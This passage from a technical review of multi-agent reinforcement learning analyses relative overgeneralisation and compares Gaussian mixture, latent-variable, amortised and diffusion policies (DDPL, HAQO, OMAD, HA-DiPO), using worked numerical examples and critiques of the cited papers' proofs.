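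### Flexible policies fall into the same trap

In the climbing game, the ideal Boltzmann target itself favours the safe action. With a temperature of 5 and a uniformly random partner, it gives A's action 3 a probability of 81% and action 1 only 11%. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly would also favour action 3. The trap does not come from a single-peak restriction, because each agent can already give its actions any probabilities, as in the three-action game of Liu, Zhong and colleagues. An entropy bonus can make the trap worse in the climbing game by keeping the partner random, although it helped in the other game.

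Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to agents learning in isolation. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) show in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that sharing information during training isn't enough to solve it. They prove that, once the critics are accurate, each actor gets the same expected gradient from its own critic as from a shared centralised critic, even though the centralised critic can represent the whole payoff table. This is because an agent's own critic averages over the partner's actions while it learns, and with a centralised critic the same averaging happens later, in the actor's update.

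In 50 runs per method of the climbing game, both kinds of agents converged to (3, 3), while a single controller choosing both actions always found (1, 1). The pair (3, 3) is not even an equilibrium, since B could gain by switching to action 2, but the agents had presumably stopped exploring before they could discover that.

Changing how agents evaluate actions can help even if the policy class stays the same. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) compares two updates on the climbing game, both with unrestricted discrete policies. After ten steps, the ordinary update had settled on the payoff of 7, while an optimistic update had reached 11. Claus and Boutilier had tried a related idea, rating each action by its highest payoff across all partner actions. By this measure, agent A's three actions are worth 11, 7 and 6, and agent B's are worth 11, 7 and 5, so both favour action 1. The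 same rule did poorly in their penalty game, where two joint actions tie for best and the agents can each choose their part of a different one.

Correlating the agents' choices during training also helps them find the best joint action. In the climbing game experiments of *AgentMixer* (2024), AgentMixer and MAT, which both do this, found that action, while MAPPO and the other baselines did not. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) reports relative overgeneralisation in value-based methods as well as policy-gradient methods. Value-based methods choose actions directly from their estimated values, so a Gaussian actor cannot be the cause in their case.

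The same averaging affects continuous actions. Wei and colleagues show that each agent's policy gradient depends on the joint action value averaged over the other agents' policies. MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG, instead averages over partner actions replayed from past experience, which leaves it vulnerable too.

Multiagent Soft Q-Learning gives each agent a soft Q-learning policy over joint actions, and the agent carries out only its own part. The temperature starts high and falls quickly, so the agents search widely before committing. In a two-agent game with two local optima, the method reached better solutions than MADDPG. This result doesn't show that allowing the policy several peaks helped, because searching over joint actions directly addresses relative overgeneralisation.

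### When a partner narrows early

Policy shape can still matter indirectly, because each agent's policy determines the averages that the others learn from. If B settles on action 3 early in the climbing game, A's three averaged values become 0, 0 and 5, which don't reflect the reward of 11 for (1, 1). If B settles on action 2 instead, they become −30, 7 and 6. In both cases, A's target has no peak at action 1 for a more flexible policy to represent. The team also stops collecting data on joint actions in which B plays 1, so even a centralised critic has to rely on old samples for them.

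Old experience can delay these changes. Claus and Boutilier observed that after B had switched from action 3 to action 2, A needed a lot of new evidence before it followed. Fu and colleagues define each agent's action value as an average over the partner behaviour stored in a replay buffer of past experience. A critic that learns this average can keep a peak for a while after the partner has dropped the matching action, but it also adjusts slowly when the partner adopts a better one.

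A Gaussian partner can cause this kind of loss in a continuous task. For example, the robot arm's two joints might earn 20 if both use a torque of −0.5, 10 if both use +0.5, and nothing if their torques don't match. Once the elbow's Gaussian has narrowed around +0.5, the shoulder's averaged value is close to 0 at −0.5 and close to 10 at +0.5. The reward of 20 is then almost absent from the shoulder's averaged values, even if the shoulder's own policy could still represent both torques.

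If the elbow instead kept half its probability at each torque, the shoulder's values would be 10 at −0.5 and 5 at +0.5, so the better plan would still have the higher value. With only 20% of the elbow's probability at −0.5, the values would be 4 and 8, and the shoulder would learn to prefer the worse plan. A second peak in the elbow's policy therefore keeps the better plan ahead only if it holds more than a third of the elbow's probability. As long as both joints keep two peaks, they will also sometimes choose torques from different plans.

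## Mixture and latent-variable policies

A mixture of Gaussians is the simplest policy that can keep half its probability at each of two torques. With K components, its density is

π(a | s) = w₁ g(a; μ₁, σ₁) + … + w_K g(a; μ_K, σ_K),

where g is the Gaussian density and the weights w₁, …, w_K are positive and add up to one. A network outputs the weights, means and spreads for the current state. To act, the agent picks a component at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws an action from that component.

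In the earlier example of a target with two equal peaks, a Gaussian on one peak had a KL of 0.69. A mixture with one component on each peak matches the target exactly, so its KL is zero. PPO and SAC both need to compute the policy's density, and a mixture's density is still a short formula. The difficulty is training the mixture weights.

### A gradient for the weights

For a single Gaussian, SAC writes the action as μ + σε and holds the random number ε fixed. The action then changes smoothly with μ and σ, so SAC can use the critic's slope to decide which way to move them. This is the reparameterisation gradient. The older likelihood-ratio gradient, which REINFORCE uses, does not include that slope and is usually much noisier.

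The choice of component breaks the reparameterisation gradient. Suppose a policy with two components draws a number u between 0 and 1, and uses the first component if u is below w₁ and the second otherwise. With u fixed, a small change in w₁ almost always leaves the action unchanged, but occasionally switches the policy to the other component. The derivative of the action with respect to w₁ is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though the expected value depends on w₁.

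He and colleagues remove the random choice by summing over all the components. Their marginalised estimator has four steps:

1. Draw one random number ε.
2. Use it to compute one action per component, aₖ = μₖ + σₖε.
3. Score each action as vₖ = Q(s, aₖ) − α log π(aₖ | s), where π is the density of the whole mixture.
4. Differentiate w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K with respect to all the policy's parameters.

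The weights now enter the sum as ordinary multipliers. Leaving the entropy bonus aside, if two components produce actions worth 10 and 4, moving 0.01 of weight from the second to the first raises the sum by 0.06. This takes K evaluations of the critic, where a Gaussian needs one. However, the gradient for each mean is also multiplied by that component's weight, so a component with a weight of 0.01 hardly learns.

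For bandits with one-dimensional actions, He and colleagues prove that the marginalised estimator has no more total variance than the likelihood-ratio estimator, under assumptions that roughly require the reward to change slowly relative to the policy's spread. The narrow bumps in Zhang and colleagues' example violate this condition for the wide Gaussian that learning starts from, so the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden peaks that matter most in that example. In measurements on four MuJoCo robots, the assumptions held more often than not, and the marginalised estimator had by far the lowest variance.

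Other workarounds did worse. With fixed, equal weights the ordinary gradient works again, but each component always supplies an equal share of the actions, so one can't explore far from the others without moving that whole share. A hybrid that used the likelihood-ratio gradient only for the weights did well on bandits but failed badly on MountainCar. A smooth approximation to the random choice of component was competitive on the standard benchmarks, but its bias made it the worst option on bandits.

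### Where mixtures beat a single Gaussian

He and colleagues then compared five-component mixtures with single Gaussians inside SAC, squashing the actions from both kinds of policy into the allowed range. This is close to a matched ablation, in which only the policy class changes. The main division is between shaped rewards, which guide the agent by rewarding progress, and unshaped rewards, which don't.

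| Tasks | Result for the mixture |
|---|---|
| 100 random bandits, each with 30 overlapping bumps | higher reward at every temperature tested |
| 57 standard tasks (7 Gym MuJoCo, 10 DeepMind Control, 30 MetaWorld, 10 MyoSuite) | about equal on average, with some clear gains in MetaWorld |
| Pendulum, Acrobot and MountainCar, shaped | small differences |
| Pendulum, Acrobot and MountainCar, unshaped | substantially higher returns |
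| FetchReach and FetchSlide, unshaped | apparently better, in 8 runs |
| 10 tasks with a simulated hand, unshaped | neither policy learned anything |

He and colleagues ran the 57 standard tasks with settings that earlier work had tuned for the single Gaussian. This put the mixture at a slight disadvantage, but it still matched the Gaussian. In some MetaWorld tasks, where a robot arm handles objects, the mixture outperformed the Gaussian by more than 20%. In two others, the mixture's return rose steadily but it almost never completed the task, while the Gaussian sometimes did. He and colleagues suggest that the mixture had settled on a stable behaviour that earned reward without completing the task.

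The results on the three unshaped control tasks are the strongest evidence. Each policy had its own tuned temperature and learning rates, and the final comparison used 200 runs per method. More Gaussian runs than mixture runs never found the goal. Cauchy policies try extreme actions far more often than Gaussian ones, yet mixtures of Cauchy distributions still beat single Cauchy policies on Pendulum and MountainCar, so the benefit doesn't seem to come merely from trying more extreme actions.

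But the hand tasks show that adding peaks to the policy is not enough when reward is too hard to find, which fits the earlier argument about a flat critic.

Islam and Huber (2025), in *Categorical Policies*, report a more general advantage. Their policy also draws a discrete mode before an action, and it learned faster than Gaussian policies on a set of DeepMind Control tasks. But He and colleagues found little difference on ten tasks from the same suite, so the advantage may depend on the tasks or on the rest of the algorithm.

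### When several components become one

A policy that can have several peaks may still end up with one, a failure known as mode collapse. A lemma from He and colleagues shows why it can persist. If the gradient is zero at a Gaussian policy, then a mixture whose components all equal that Gaussian also has zero gradient, whatever the weights. In the two-peak example, a mixture with both components on the same peak has essentially the same KL as a single Gaussian, 0.69, and the gradient does not push the components apart.

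In the control tasks of He and colleagues, the mixture weights became less even during training but did not collapse entirely onto one component, and in most tasks the components stayed well separated. Five components did slightly better than two in the MetaWorld tasks where mixtures had the clearest advantage, but eight brought no consistent gain over five.

Some algorithms are designed to push the components apart. Kim, Kirjonen and Hämäläinen (2022), in *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control*, trained a mixture to play simulated billiards, where several shots may pocket the ball but an error of a degree or two can ruin any of them. They added a distance-based term to encourage diverse strategies and a schedule that shifts from diverse shots to the most successful ones. The trained policies could produce four different shots for the same arrangement of balls.

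### One random draw for a whole episode

A mixture picks a new component at every step. Suppose the robot arm must swing in one direction for ten steps, and the mixture gives both directions equal weight. Unless the arm's movement changes the weights, all ten choices agree in only one of 512 episodes on average. A latent-variable policy can instead draw a random variable z at the start of the episode and use it in every later choice.

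*Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents Reparameterized Policy Gradient (RPG), an algorithm based on this idea. For a given z, each action still comes from a single Gaussian. Different values of z can give different Gaussians, so the overall policy can have many peaks.

The policy network could simply ignore z, which would be another form of mode collapse. RPG therefore trains a second network, p, to predict z from the state and action. The reward at each step becomes

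r/T − α log π(a | s, z) + β log p(z | s, a),

where T is a temperature. The first two terms are the familiar reward and entropy bonus. The third is large when the agent's behaviour reveals which z it drew, so it favours policies that behave differently for different z.

This objective comes from a variational bound, a quantity that is easier to maximise than the one of real interest and never exceeds it. Let O be the event that a trajectory τ is optimal, with a probability that grows as exp(R(τ)/T), where R(τ) is its total reward. Then

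log p(O) ≥ average of [log p(O | τ) + log p(τ) + log p(z | τ) − log π(z, τ)],

where p(τ) is a fixed prior over trajectories and the average runs over the policy's own latents and trajectories. The gap between the two sides is a KL divergence from the policy to the distribution of optimal trajectories and their latents. Like the Gaussian's update, this version of the KL barely penalises a narrow policy for a peak it cannot also cover. But a policy that can represent all the peaks reaches its lowest KL by covering them.

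The coefficient β needs careful tuning. In a maze experiment, values between 0.001 and 0.01 worked well. With larger values, the policy kept exploring without using what it had found, and at 0.0001 it did not use z.

The same maze, a 5 × 5 grid of rooms joined by narrow passages, also shows the effect on exploration. The agent started in the centre and received no task reward, only a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. RPG quickly reached most of the rooms, while a Gaussian policy with the same bonus covered only the right-hand part within the sample budget. The Gaussian policy could concentrate on only one region at a time, and moved on only after the bonus there had faded. Extra peaks in the policy can therefore help before the agent finds any task reward, if a bonus creates peaks in the critic's value estimates for the policy to follow.

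Huang and colleagues also tested six robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robot hand, that gave a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. In the closest comparison, where all the algorithms received the same exploration bonus, RPG consistently beat a nearly identical version without a latent variable. The gain could come partly from the term that rewards predictable latents, which that version also lacked. RPG had no advantage when a two-legged robot had to run backward for a sparse reward. There were only two directions to try, and the Gaussian policy could try them one after the other.

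In the same maze, Huang and colleagues found that their Gaussian mixture explored less well than a single Gaussian, and they attributed this to numerical problems with the mixture's log-density. The marginalised estimator came three years later, so the result may be due more to the training method than to mixtures themselves.

### Turning noise directly into actions

An amortised actor draws fresh noise z at every step and uses one network to compute an action from the state and the noise, a = f(s, z). Soft Q-learning used such an actor and trained it by pushing sampled actions apart. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (Wang, Liu and Pan, 2025) trains it more directly, by backpropagating the critic's gradient through f. An amortised actor has no formula for its action density, but this reparameterisation gradient doesn't require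 one.

Without a density, however, the algorithm can't compute an entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues, who note that entropy does not favour separate peaks anyway, replace it with

D(s) = average of log ‖x − y‖,

where x and y are two actions drawn independently from the policy in state s. The algorithm estimates D from eight such pairs and adjusts its coefficient automatically to reach a chosen level of diversity.

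The logarithm changes which distributions count as more diverse. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and half of them form a tight cluster at each end. Two random actions are then about 1 apart on average, compared with 0.67 for a uniform distribution, so the clusters are more diverse by the plain average. If actions within a cluster are about 0.01 apart, the logarithm reverses the order, because the typical (geometric mean) distance is 0.14 for the clusters and 0.45 for the uniform distribution. Because this term prevents actions from bunching together, it does not favour tight, separate peaks either, and those still have to come from the critic.

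Wang and colleagues tested the method on three mazes in which a ball earned a reward of 100 for reaching any of several goals and nothing otherwise. They first set each algorithm's randomness to the highest level that still allowed it to reach the best success rate. The amortised actor and soft Q-learning reached the most goals, and the amortised actor learned faster. SAC's Gaussian policy learned to reach one goal reliably but struggled to reach several.

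Extra peaks therefore affected how many goals a method reached more than whether it found any reward. Methods that reached more goals did not necessarily learn faster. Soft Q-learning reached many goals but learned slowly, while DACER, a diffusion method that adjusts its diversity by adding Gaussian noise, learned quickly but reached few.

Having alternatives did help when the maze changed. After Wang and colleagues removed half the goals or blocked the shortest routes, the amortised actor was the most likely to succeed at least once in five attempts. It was the best method on three of six ordinary MuJoCo tasks.

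### A separate critic for each route

An expressive policy can also collapse to one solution because its critic assigns that solution a higher value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of an 80-step route has a discounted value of 0.45 at the start, compared with 0.20 for a 160-step route. Even when the routes are equally long, the critic's values rise along whichever route the agent finds first, and the agent then keeps following it.

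*Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an algorithm called DDiffPG. It groups successful trajectories by similarity, treats each group as a mode, and trains a separate critic for each. Every update of its diffusion policy includes data from all the groups, so a short route can't displace a long one. It also trains another critic only on an exploration bonus.

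In four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, DDiffPG found an average of 2, 2, 4.3 and 3.8 modes. Other diffusion policies with the same bonus found at most one, so using a diffusion policy was not enough to preserve several modes. But TD3, an improved version of DDPG with a deterministic actor, also succeeded in every test episode in three of the mazes, using a single route. DDiffPG had a clear advantage only in the maze where the easier goal gave a smaller reward, with a success rate of 100% compared with 75% for TD3.

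RPG explored these mazes widely but succeeded in at most half the episodes. Li, Krohn and colleagues suggest that its latents sometimes led to modes that did not exist.

DDiffPG's grouping can't help the agent find its first reward, because it starts from trajectories that have already reached a goal. The designer also has to choose which feature of the trajectories to compare, such as the robot's position in the maze.

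| Policy | Number of modes | Density | Protection against collapse | Training stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | at most about one per component | known | entropy bonus only | stable with the marginalised estimator |
| RPG | no fixed limit | known for a given z, but hard to average over z | a network that predicts z | good in its own tests, unreliable in the DDiffPG mazes |
| Amortised actor | no fixed limit | unknown | log-distance term | good with the reparameterisation gradient |
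| DDiffPG | one per group of successful trajectories | unknown | separate critics and mixed batches | reliable, but slower to learn when exploration is hard |

### From one agent to a team

All these experiments used a single agent, and the team experiments by Zhang and colleagues used diffusion policies. How mixture policies would perform in those team experiments is therefore an open question, although much of the method should still apply.

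The marginalised estimator would need few changes. Each agent could hold its partners' sampled actions fixed and sum over its own components. With five agents and five components each, that takes 25 critic evaluations per state, whereas summing over every combination would take 3,125. The joint density would still be a product of known densities, so PPO-style updates would remain possible. But the sum removes only the noise from an agent's own choice of component, so the noise from its partners' choices would remain and could grow with team size.

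Drawing the latent z once per episode might help a team more than a single agent. Suppose two agents have two good plans and must both follow the same one for ten steps. They succeed about once in 524,000 episodes if each independently picks a plan at random at every step, but in half of episodes if each picks once and keeps to that plan. With five agents that each pick once, the success rate falls to one in 16 unless they share the latent.

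Diversity terms might stop one agent from dropping an action that its partner's best plan depends on, but they would also keep the agents trying mismatched actions after they have found a good plan.

The closest existing test is by Wei and colleagues, who tried Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, a method with amortised actors, in a two-agent game. The game had a single state and one action dimension per agent. According to *CURO*, the method does not scale well to large teams because the joint action space grows exponentially with the number of agents. Success in such a small game is therefore weak evidence that the method would succeed in larger ones.

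## Diffusion policies trained from reward

Several recent algorithms give every agent in a team a diffusion policy, which uses the kind of model best known for generating images. The policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small learned corrections. Unlike a mixture, which has a fixed number of components, it can produce an action distribution whose number of peaks differs from one situation to the next.

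### From noise to an action

The construction starts from a process that destroys actions. Take an action a₀ and mix in more and more noise over H stages. At stage h it has become

aₕ = √cₕ × a₀ + √(1 − cₕ) × ε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution and cₕ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. By the last stage, almost nothing of the original action remains.

A diffusion policy runs this process backwards. In DDPL, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, an agent in state s acts as follows:

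1. It draws a_H from a standard normal distribution.
2. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, it computes aₕ₋₁ = (aₕ + βₕ f(aₕ, h, s)) / √(1 − βₕ) + σₕε, with fresh noise ε at every step.
3. It replaces a₀ with the nearest action that the environment allows.

A fixed schedule supplies the step sizes βₕ, and σₕ² = βₕ/(1 − βₕ). The network f approximates the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy actions at stage h. The score points toward where noisy versions of the desired actions are more common.

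Replacing an out-of-range sample with the nearest allowed action can itself create peaks at the limits of the range. With a standard normal sample and an allowed range of −1 to 1, about 16% of the actions would land exactly on each limit. HA-DiPO, an algorithm that Li, Xiao and colleagues designed for robots carrying a load, squashes the sample with tanh instead. This keeps the density smooth, so the algorithm can correct for the squashing when it estimates entropy.

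Each step adds Gaussian noise to a computed mean, yet the final distribution can have several peaks. Li, Xiao and colleagues point out that this is possible because the neural network f, which is used to compute the mean, depends nonlinearly on the current sample aₕ. If the mean were a linear function of aₕ, the result would be Gaussian after any number of steps, because a linear function of a Gaussian variable plus independent Gaussian noise is also Gaussian.

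Suppose the desired actions are −0.5 and 0.5, equally often. When c is below 0.8, the noisy actions have a single peak at zero, and the score pulls every sample towards the middle. Above 0.8, the peak splits in two. At c = 0.96, the score pulls a sample at 0.1 towards 0.41, and a sample at −0.1 towards −0.41. Small random differences early in the process thus determine which peak the sample reaches, and later steps move it closer to that peak.

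### Two obstacles to learning from reward

An image generator learns its score from examples. The training algorithm adds a known amount of noise to a picture and adjusts the network to point back towards the original. An agent learning from reward should imitate the Boltzmann target, but before the update it has no samples from that target, only a critic that can rate any action.

The second obstacle is that the probability density of an action is intractable. Many noise sequences can lead to the same action, and the action's density is an integral over all of them. With 20 denoising steps and a one-dimensional action, the integral is over 20 intermediate values. The usual entropy bonus and PPO's probability ratio both require this density, so neither can be used.

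Four algorithms for teams deal with these obstacles in two ways. In DDPL, each agent imitates its own sampled actions, with more weight on the better ones. HAQO, from *Heterogeneous Agent Q-weighted Policy Optimization* (Lin and Lee, 2026), does the same with different weights. OMAD (Li, Zhong and colleagues) and HA-DiPO send the critic's gradient back through the denoising steps, without using examples, and replace the entropy with a computable quantity.

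| Algorithm | How the actors learn | What keeps the actions varied | Order of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPL | imitate own samples, with exponential weights | gradual updates | each agent responds to the old policies |
| HAQO | imitate samples, with weights for above-average actions only | random actions mixed into training | one agent after another |
| OMAD | follow the critic's gradient | lower bound on entropy | all agents together |
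| HA-DiPO | follow the critic's gradient | lower bound on entropy | one agent after another |

### DDPL: imitating the better samples

DDPL uses the gradual target described earlier, the old policy multiplied by exp(ηQ̄/(1 − γ)), where Q̄ is the averaged action value and η is a learning rate. The algorithm draws N actions a₁, …, a_N from the old policy and minimises

(1/N) × [w₁ℓ(a₁) + … + w_N ℓ(a_N)], with wⱼ = exp(ηQ̄(s, aⱼ)/(1 − γ)).

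Here ℓ(a) is the ordinary denoising error for one action. It is the sum over stages h of

βₕ × average of ‖f(√cₕ a + √(1 − cₕ) ε, h, s) + ε/√(1 − cₕ)‖².

(Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before the last term. Taken literally, that would teach the network to point away from the good actions. The score formula that Lin and Lee derive implies the plus sign.)

The weights come from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by its density under the target divided by its density under the distribution it came from. The old policy's density is a factor in the target, so it cancels and leaves only the exponential, up to a constant. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to sample from the target or compute any action's probability.

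In the earlier arm example, matching torques earn 20 at −0.5 and 10 at +0.5. If the elbow chooses each of these torques half the time, the shoulder's averaged values are 10 at −0.5, 5 at +0.5 and 0 at 0. Suppose the shoulder's old policy has produced each of these three actions once. The table shows the actions' weights for two values of η/(1 − γ).

| Sampled torque | Q̄ | Weight at 0.1 | Share | Weight at 1 | Share |
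|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 2.72 | 50.6% | 22,026 | 99.3% |
| +0.5 | 5 | 1.65 | 30.7% | 148 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 18.6% | 1 | 0.005% |

At 0.1, the new policy favours −0.5 but keeps the alternatives. The best estimate of the original action is close to the weighted average, about −0.10, when a sample is almost pure noise, but it is still +0.5 for a lightly noised sample near +0.5. The network learns both estimates, so the final distribution has peaks of different heights.

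At 1, the best sample supplies nearly the whole training signal. The effective sample size of the three samples, which is the squared sum of their weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 2.6 to 1.01. If the critic has overrated that action, nothing in the batch corrects the mistake.

One epoch of the full algorithm has four parts:

1. The agents act for a number of steps and store the experience in a buffer.
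2. Each agent takes a batch from the buffer and draws N actions from its current policy in each of the next states.
3. Each agent updates its own critic. The target for an action is the reward plus γ times the critic's average value over the N next actions.
4. Each agent takes one gradient step on the weighted loss, using the same sampled actions.

Each critic takes the state and its own agent's action as input, but not the partners' actions, so it learns a value averaged over the partners' actions in the replay buffer. If the buffer goes back many epochs, part of that average reflects partner policies that have since changed.

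The algorithm also omits the constant that would make the weights average to one in each state. This would not change the best network if there were only one state, but the same network is trained on all states, so states with higher values count for more. With η/(1 − γ) = 0.01, a state whose values are all 100 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, even if its actions are all equally good.

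Theorem 4.1 bounds how far the new policy can be from its target. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, the squared distance is at most the sum of two terms:

- The first comes from replacing a continuous process with H steps. It shrinks roughly as 1/H² and grows with the square of the number of action components.
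- The second comes from using N samples. It shrinks as 1/√N and grows as the target moves away from the distribution that supplied the samples.

The second term can grow sharply. If the weights are scaled to average one, it grows by a factor equal to the fourth root of the average of w⁴. When the target covers only the best 1% of the old policy's actions, this factor is about 32, and offsetting it takes 1,000 times as many samples. The hidden constant also depends on the largest weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample from the old policy, which should approach the target as learning converges.

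The theorem covers one state, takes the critic's values as given and assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, whereas the algorithm takes a single gradient step. The first term, written in full, is proportional to log⁶H/H². This is about 1.8 for 20 steps, but the squared distance being bounded can never exceed 1. Unless the hidden constant is small, the theorem guarantees nothing about a policy with 20 steps, though it still shows how the errors scale.

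DDPL has no entropy bonus, so its second peak is temporary unless the peaks are exactly equal. With a fixed critic, k exact updates would multiply the starting policy by exp(kηQ̄/(1 − γ)), which is like dividing the temperature by k. In the example with η/(1 − γ) = 0.1, the preference for −0.5 over +0.5 grows by a factor of 1.65 per epoch and reaches 148 after ten. Slower updates give the team more time to try both torques, but reweighting can't restore a peak once it has disappeared from the samples.

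### HAQO: only the above-average actions

Lin and Lee adapt QVPO, a single-agent algorithm, to teams. HAQO also minimises a weighted denoising error, but its weight is based on the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the policy's average. Negative weights would reward the network for denoising badly, so HAQO sets them to zero. One version of the weight is

w = max(0, advantage − average advantage),

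and another also discards positive advantages below a threshold.

This weighting removes a second peak much more readily than DDPL's exponential does. In the example above, the average value is 5. The torque of −0.5 gets a weight of 5, and both other actions get zero, including the +0.5 that DDPL kept at 31%. A second peak closer in value to the best lasts only slightly longer. With values of 10, 9 and 0, the first exact update keeps both good torques, at 58% and 42%. The new average is then about 9.6, so the torque worth 9 is below average and the second update removes it. In practice, HAQO removes it more slowly because it takes smaller steps and penalises large changes to the policy.

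What keeps the policy from collapsing is a second loss. HAQO draws actions uniformly from the whole allowed range and trains the network to denoise those as well, with a coefficient αᵢ. The best network for the combined loss reproduces a blend of the weighted actions and uniform noise, in which the noise has a share of

αᵢ / (average weight + αᵢ).

In the first example, with an average weight of 5/3 and αᵢ = 0.05, the share of noise is about 3%. The policy then mostly repeats its best action and occasionally picks one at random, so a second peak gets no more protection than any other action. If the advantages shrink towards zero late in training, the share of noise rises unless the algorithm rescales the advantages.

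Lin and Lee prove that a small uniform loss keeps the policy's actions spread out, but actions can be spread out without forming separate peaks. Their tests suggest that a diffusion policy doesn't reliably stay diverse on its own. In a task with two agents and three landmarks, the agents covered only two landmarks without the uniform loss.

HAQO also filters actions when it collects experience. Each agent draws several candidates, scores them with its critic and takes the highest-scoring one. With four candidates from a policy split evenly between two peaks, the agent acts from the lower-rated peak only if all four candidates come from it, which happens about 6% of the time. The actions stored in the buffer are therefore much less varied than the policy. As written, the critic also takes the partners' actions as input, which an agent acting on its own would not know.

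The agents update one after another in random order, and each responds to the new policies of those before it. In the arm example, suppose the shoulder updates first and settles on −0.5. The elbow's values then become 20 for −0.5 and 0 for +0.5, instead of the 10 and 5 it would have had with simultaneous updates. Updating in turn makes the agents agree faster, but not necessarily on the better plan. If the elbow had started with 80% of its probability at +0.5, the shoulder would have preferred +0.5, and the elbow would have followed.

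According to Lin and Lee's main theorem, each round of updates improves the team's return, apart from penalties for large steps and critic error. The proof doesn't establish this. One step adds the non-negative uniform loss to a lower bound on the improvement, which could lift the bound above the true improvement. An earlier step drops a non-negative term from an upper bound, which is also invalid. The printed algorithm includes PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities, which Lin and Lee describe as intractable for diffusion policies, so any implementation has to approximate it.

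### A computable stand-in for entropy

OMAD and HA-DiPO keep the maximum-entropy objective and replace the entropy itself. Both build on DIME, a single-agent algorithm. The probability of one action is out of reach, but the probability of a whole denoising path, from the initial noise to the final action, is a product of Gaussian densities. For agent i,

entropy of πᵢ ≥ average of [log q(a₁, …, a_H | a₀) − log p(a₀, …, a_H)],

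where p is the density of the path under the policy and q is the density that the fixed noising process gives to the same path in reverse. An exact formula would replace q with the policy's own distribution over the paths that end in a₀, which nobody can compute. The agents draw their noise independently, so the entropy of the joint policy is the sum of the individual entropies, and Theorem 4.1 of Li, Zhong and colleagues accordingly adds up one bound per agent.

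Li, Xiao and colleagues show that the true entropy exceeds the bound by exactly the average KL divergence from the policy's own path distribution to q. They also show that training the actor minimises the sum of this gap and the KL divergence from the policy to the Boltzmann target. The algorithm therefore favours policies whose paths resemble the noising process in reverse, even if another policy would match the target better.

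A loose bound on entropy can miss the difference between a policy with two peaks and a policy with one, as a crude example shows. The first policy has a single denoising step. It draws z from a standard normal distribution and outputs 0.5 if z is positive and −0.5 if z is negative, plus a little noise. The second policy always outputs 0.5 plus the same noise. The first policy's entropy is higher by ln 2, or 0.69, because it has two peaks. But a single noising step has to erase the action completely, so q does not depend on which peak the action came from, and the bound is the same for both policies.

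The missing 0.69 equals the reduction in KL that a policy gets from covering two equal peaks instead of one. With a bound this loose, keeping the second peak would not improve the objective. Using more and smaller steps lets the denoising paths follow the reversed noising process more closely, which can shrink the gap.

### OMAD: one critic and one loss for the team

OMAD's critic predicts a distribution of returns for each joint action, represented as probabilities on a fixed grid of values. The target is the reward plus γ times the predicted distribution for the next state, including every agent's entropy bound multiplied by the temperature α. This critic can distinguish an action that always returns 1 from one that returns 100 once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise. Li, Zhong and colleagues expect the extra detail to make learning more stable when several random policies interact.

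The actors don't use that detail, because their update depends only on the mean, which is 1 in both cases. The grid also needs an upper limit set in advance, and it underestimates rare returns above that limit. In one reported test on the Ant robot, a limit of 200 severely reduced performance.

To update the actors, all agents generate actions from fresh noise, and the critic rates the joint action. A single loss then adjusts every actor to increase

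Q(s, a) + α × (bound for agent 1 + … + bound for agent n).

The gradient runs from the critic through each agent's final action and back through all its denoising steps.

Lin and Lee argue that simultaneous updates conflict, which can happen when the steps are large. Suppose the reward is −(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² and both actions start at 0. If only one agent moves, its best action is 1. If both move to 1, the reward stays at −1, but if each moves only to 0.1, it rises to −0.64. With one shared critic, small simultaneous steps increase the team's objective, so OMAD's update isn't unsound in itself, but it depends on steps small enough for the critic's slope to stay accurate.

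The loss trains the joint policy towards a Boltzmann distribution over joint actions. For the arm, this distribution has peaks where the two torques match and almost no probability where they differ. If each actor's policy had two peaks and the actors sampled independently, their torques would often differ, so the loss can push each actor towards a single peak even though its network could represent two.

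OMAD adjusts α automatically to keep the total entropy bound near a chosen level. α should rise when the bound falls below that level. Minimising the printed formula, as described, does the opposite, so the formula presumably contains a sign error. The adjustment is useful because OMAD is sensitive to α. On Ant, a fixed value of 0.1 prevented convergence, while 0.01 worked well. A loose bound also causes trouble here, because if it understates the entropy, the algorithm keeps raising α for a policy that is already random enough.

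### HA-DiPO: two robots and a load

HA-DiPO combines the entropy bound with updating the actors one at a time in random order. While one actor learns, the algorithm treats its teammates' actions as constants. It trains two centralised critics and uses the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. Li, Xiao and colleagues prove that a full round of updates never lowers the team's return plus the entropy bounds, if the values are exact and no single update makes things worse in any state. Because the proof uses the bounds, it doesn't guarantee an improvement in return plus true entropy.

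They applied the algorithm to a pair of legged robots, one of which also has wheels. The robots carry a long cylinder that rests unattached on their backs, so a slip by one robot disturbs the other. Five times a second, each robot's diffusion policy takes eight denoising steps to choose a velocity, turning rate, body height and pitch. A separate controller, trained beforehand and then frozen, moves the joints. Each robot observes its own state and the load but receives no information from its partner.

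The reward is dense. At every step, it measures how well the load follows the commanded motion and subtracts penalties for poor support. The experiment therefore tests coordination more than the ability to find a rare reward.

In the main simulation test, the robots followed seven commands, such as moving sideways or turning on the spot, in 448 episodes for each of three training runs. They survived an episode if they lasted 19.8 seconds without a failure. They succeeded if they also kept the load's velocity within 0.10 m/s of the command and its tilt within 5° for at least 90% of the time after the first two seconds. HAPPO, in the table, is related to MAPPO and updates agents one after another.

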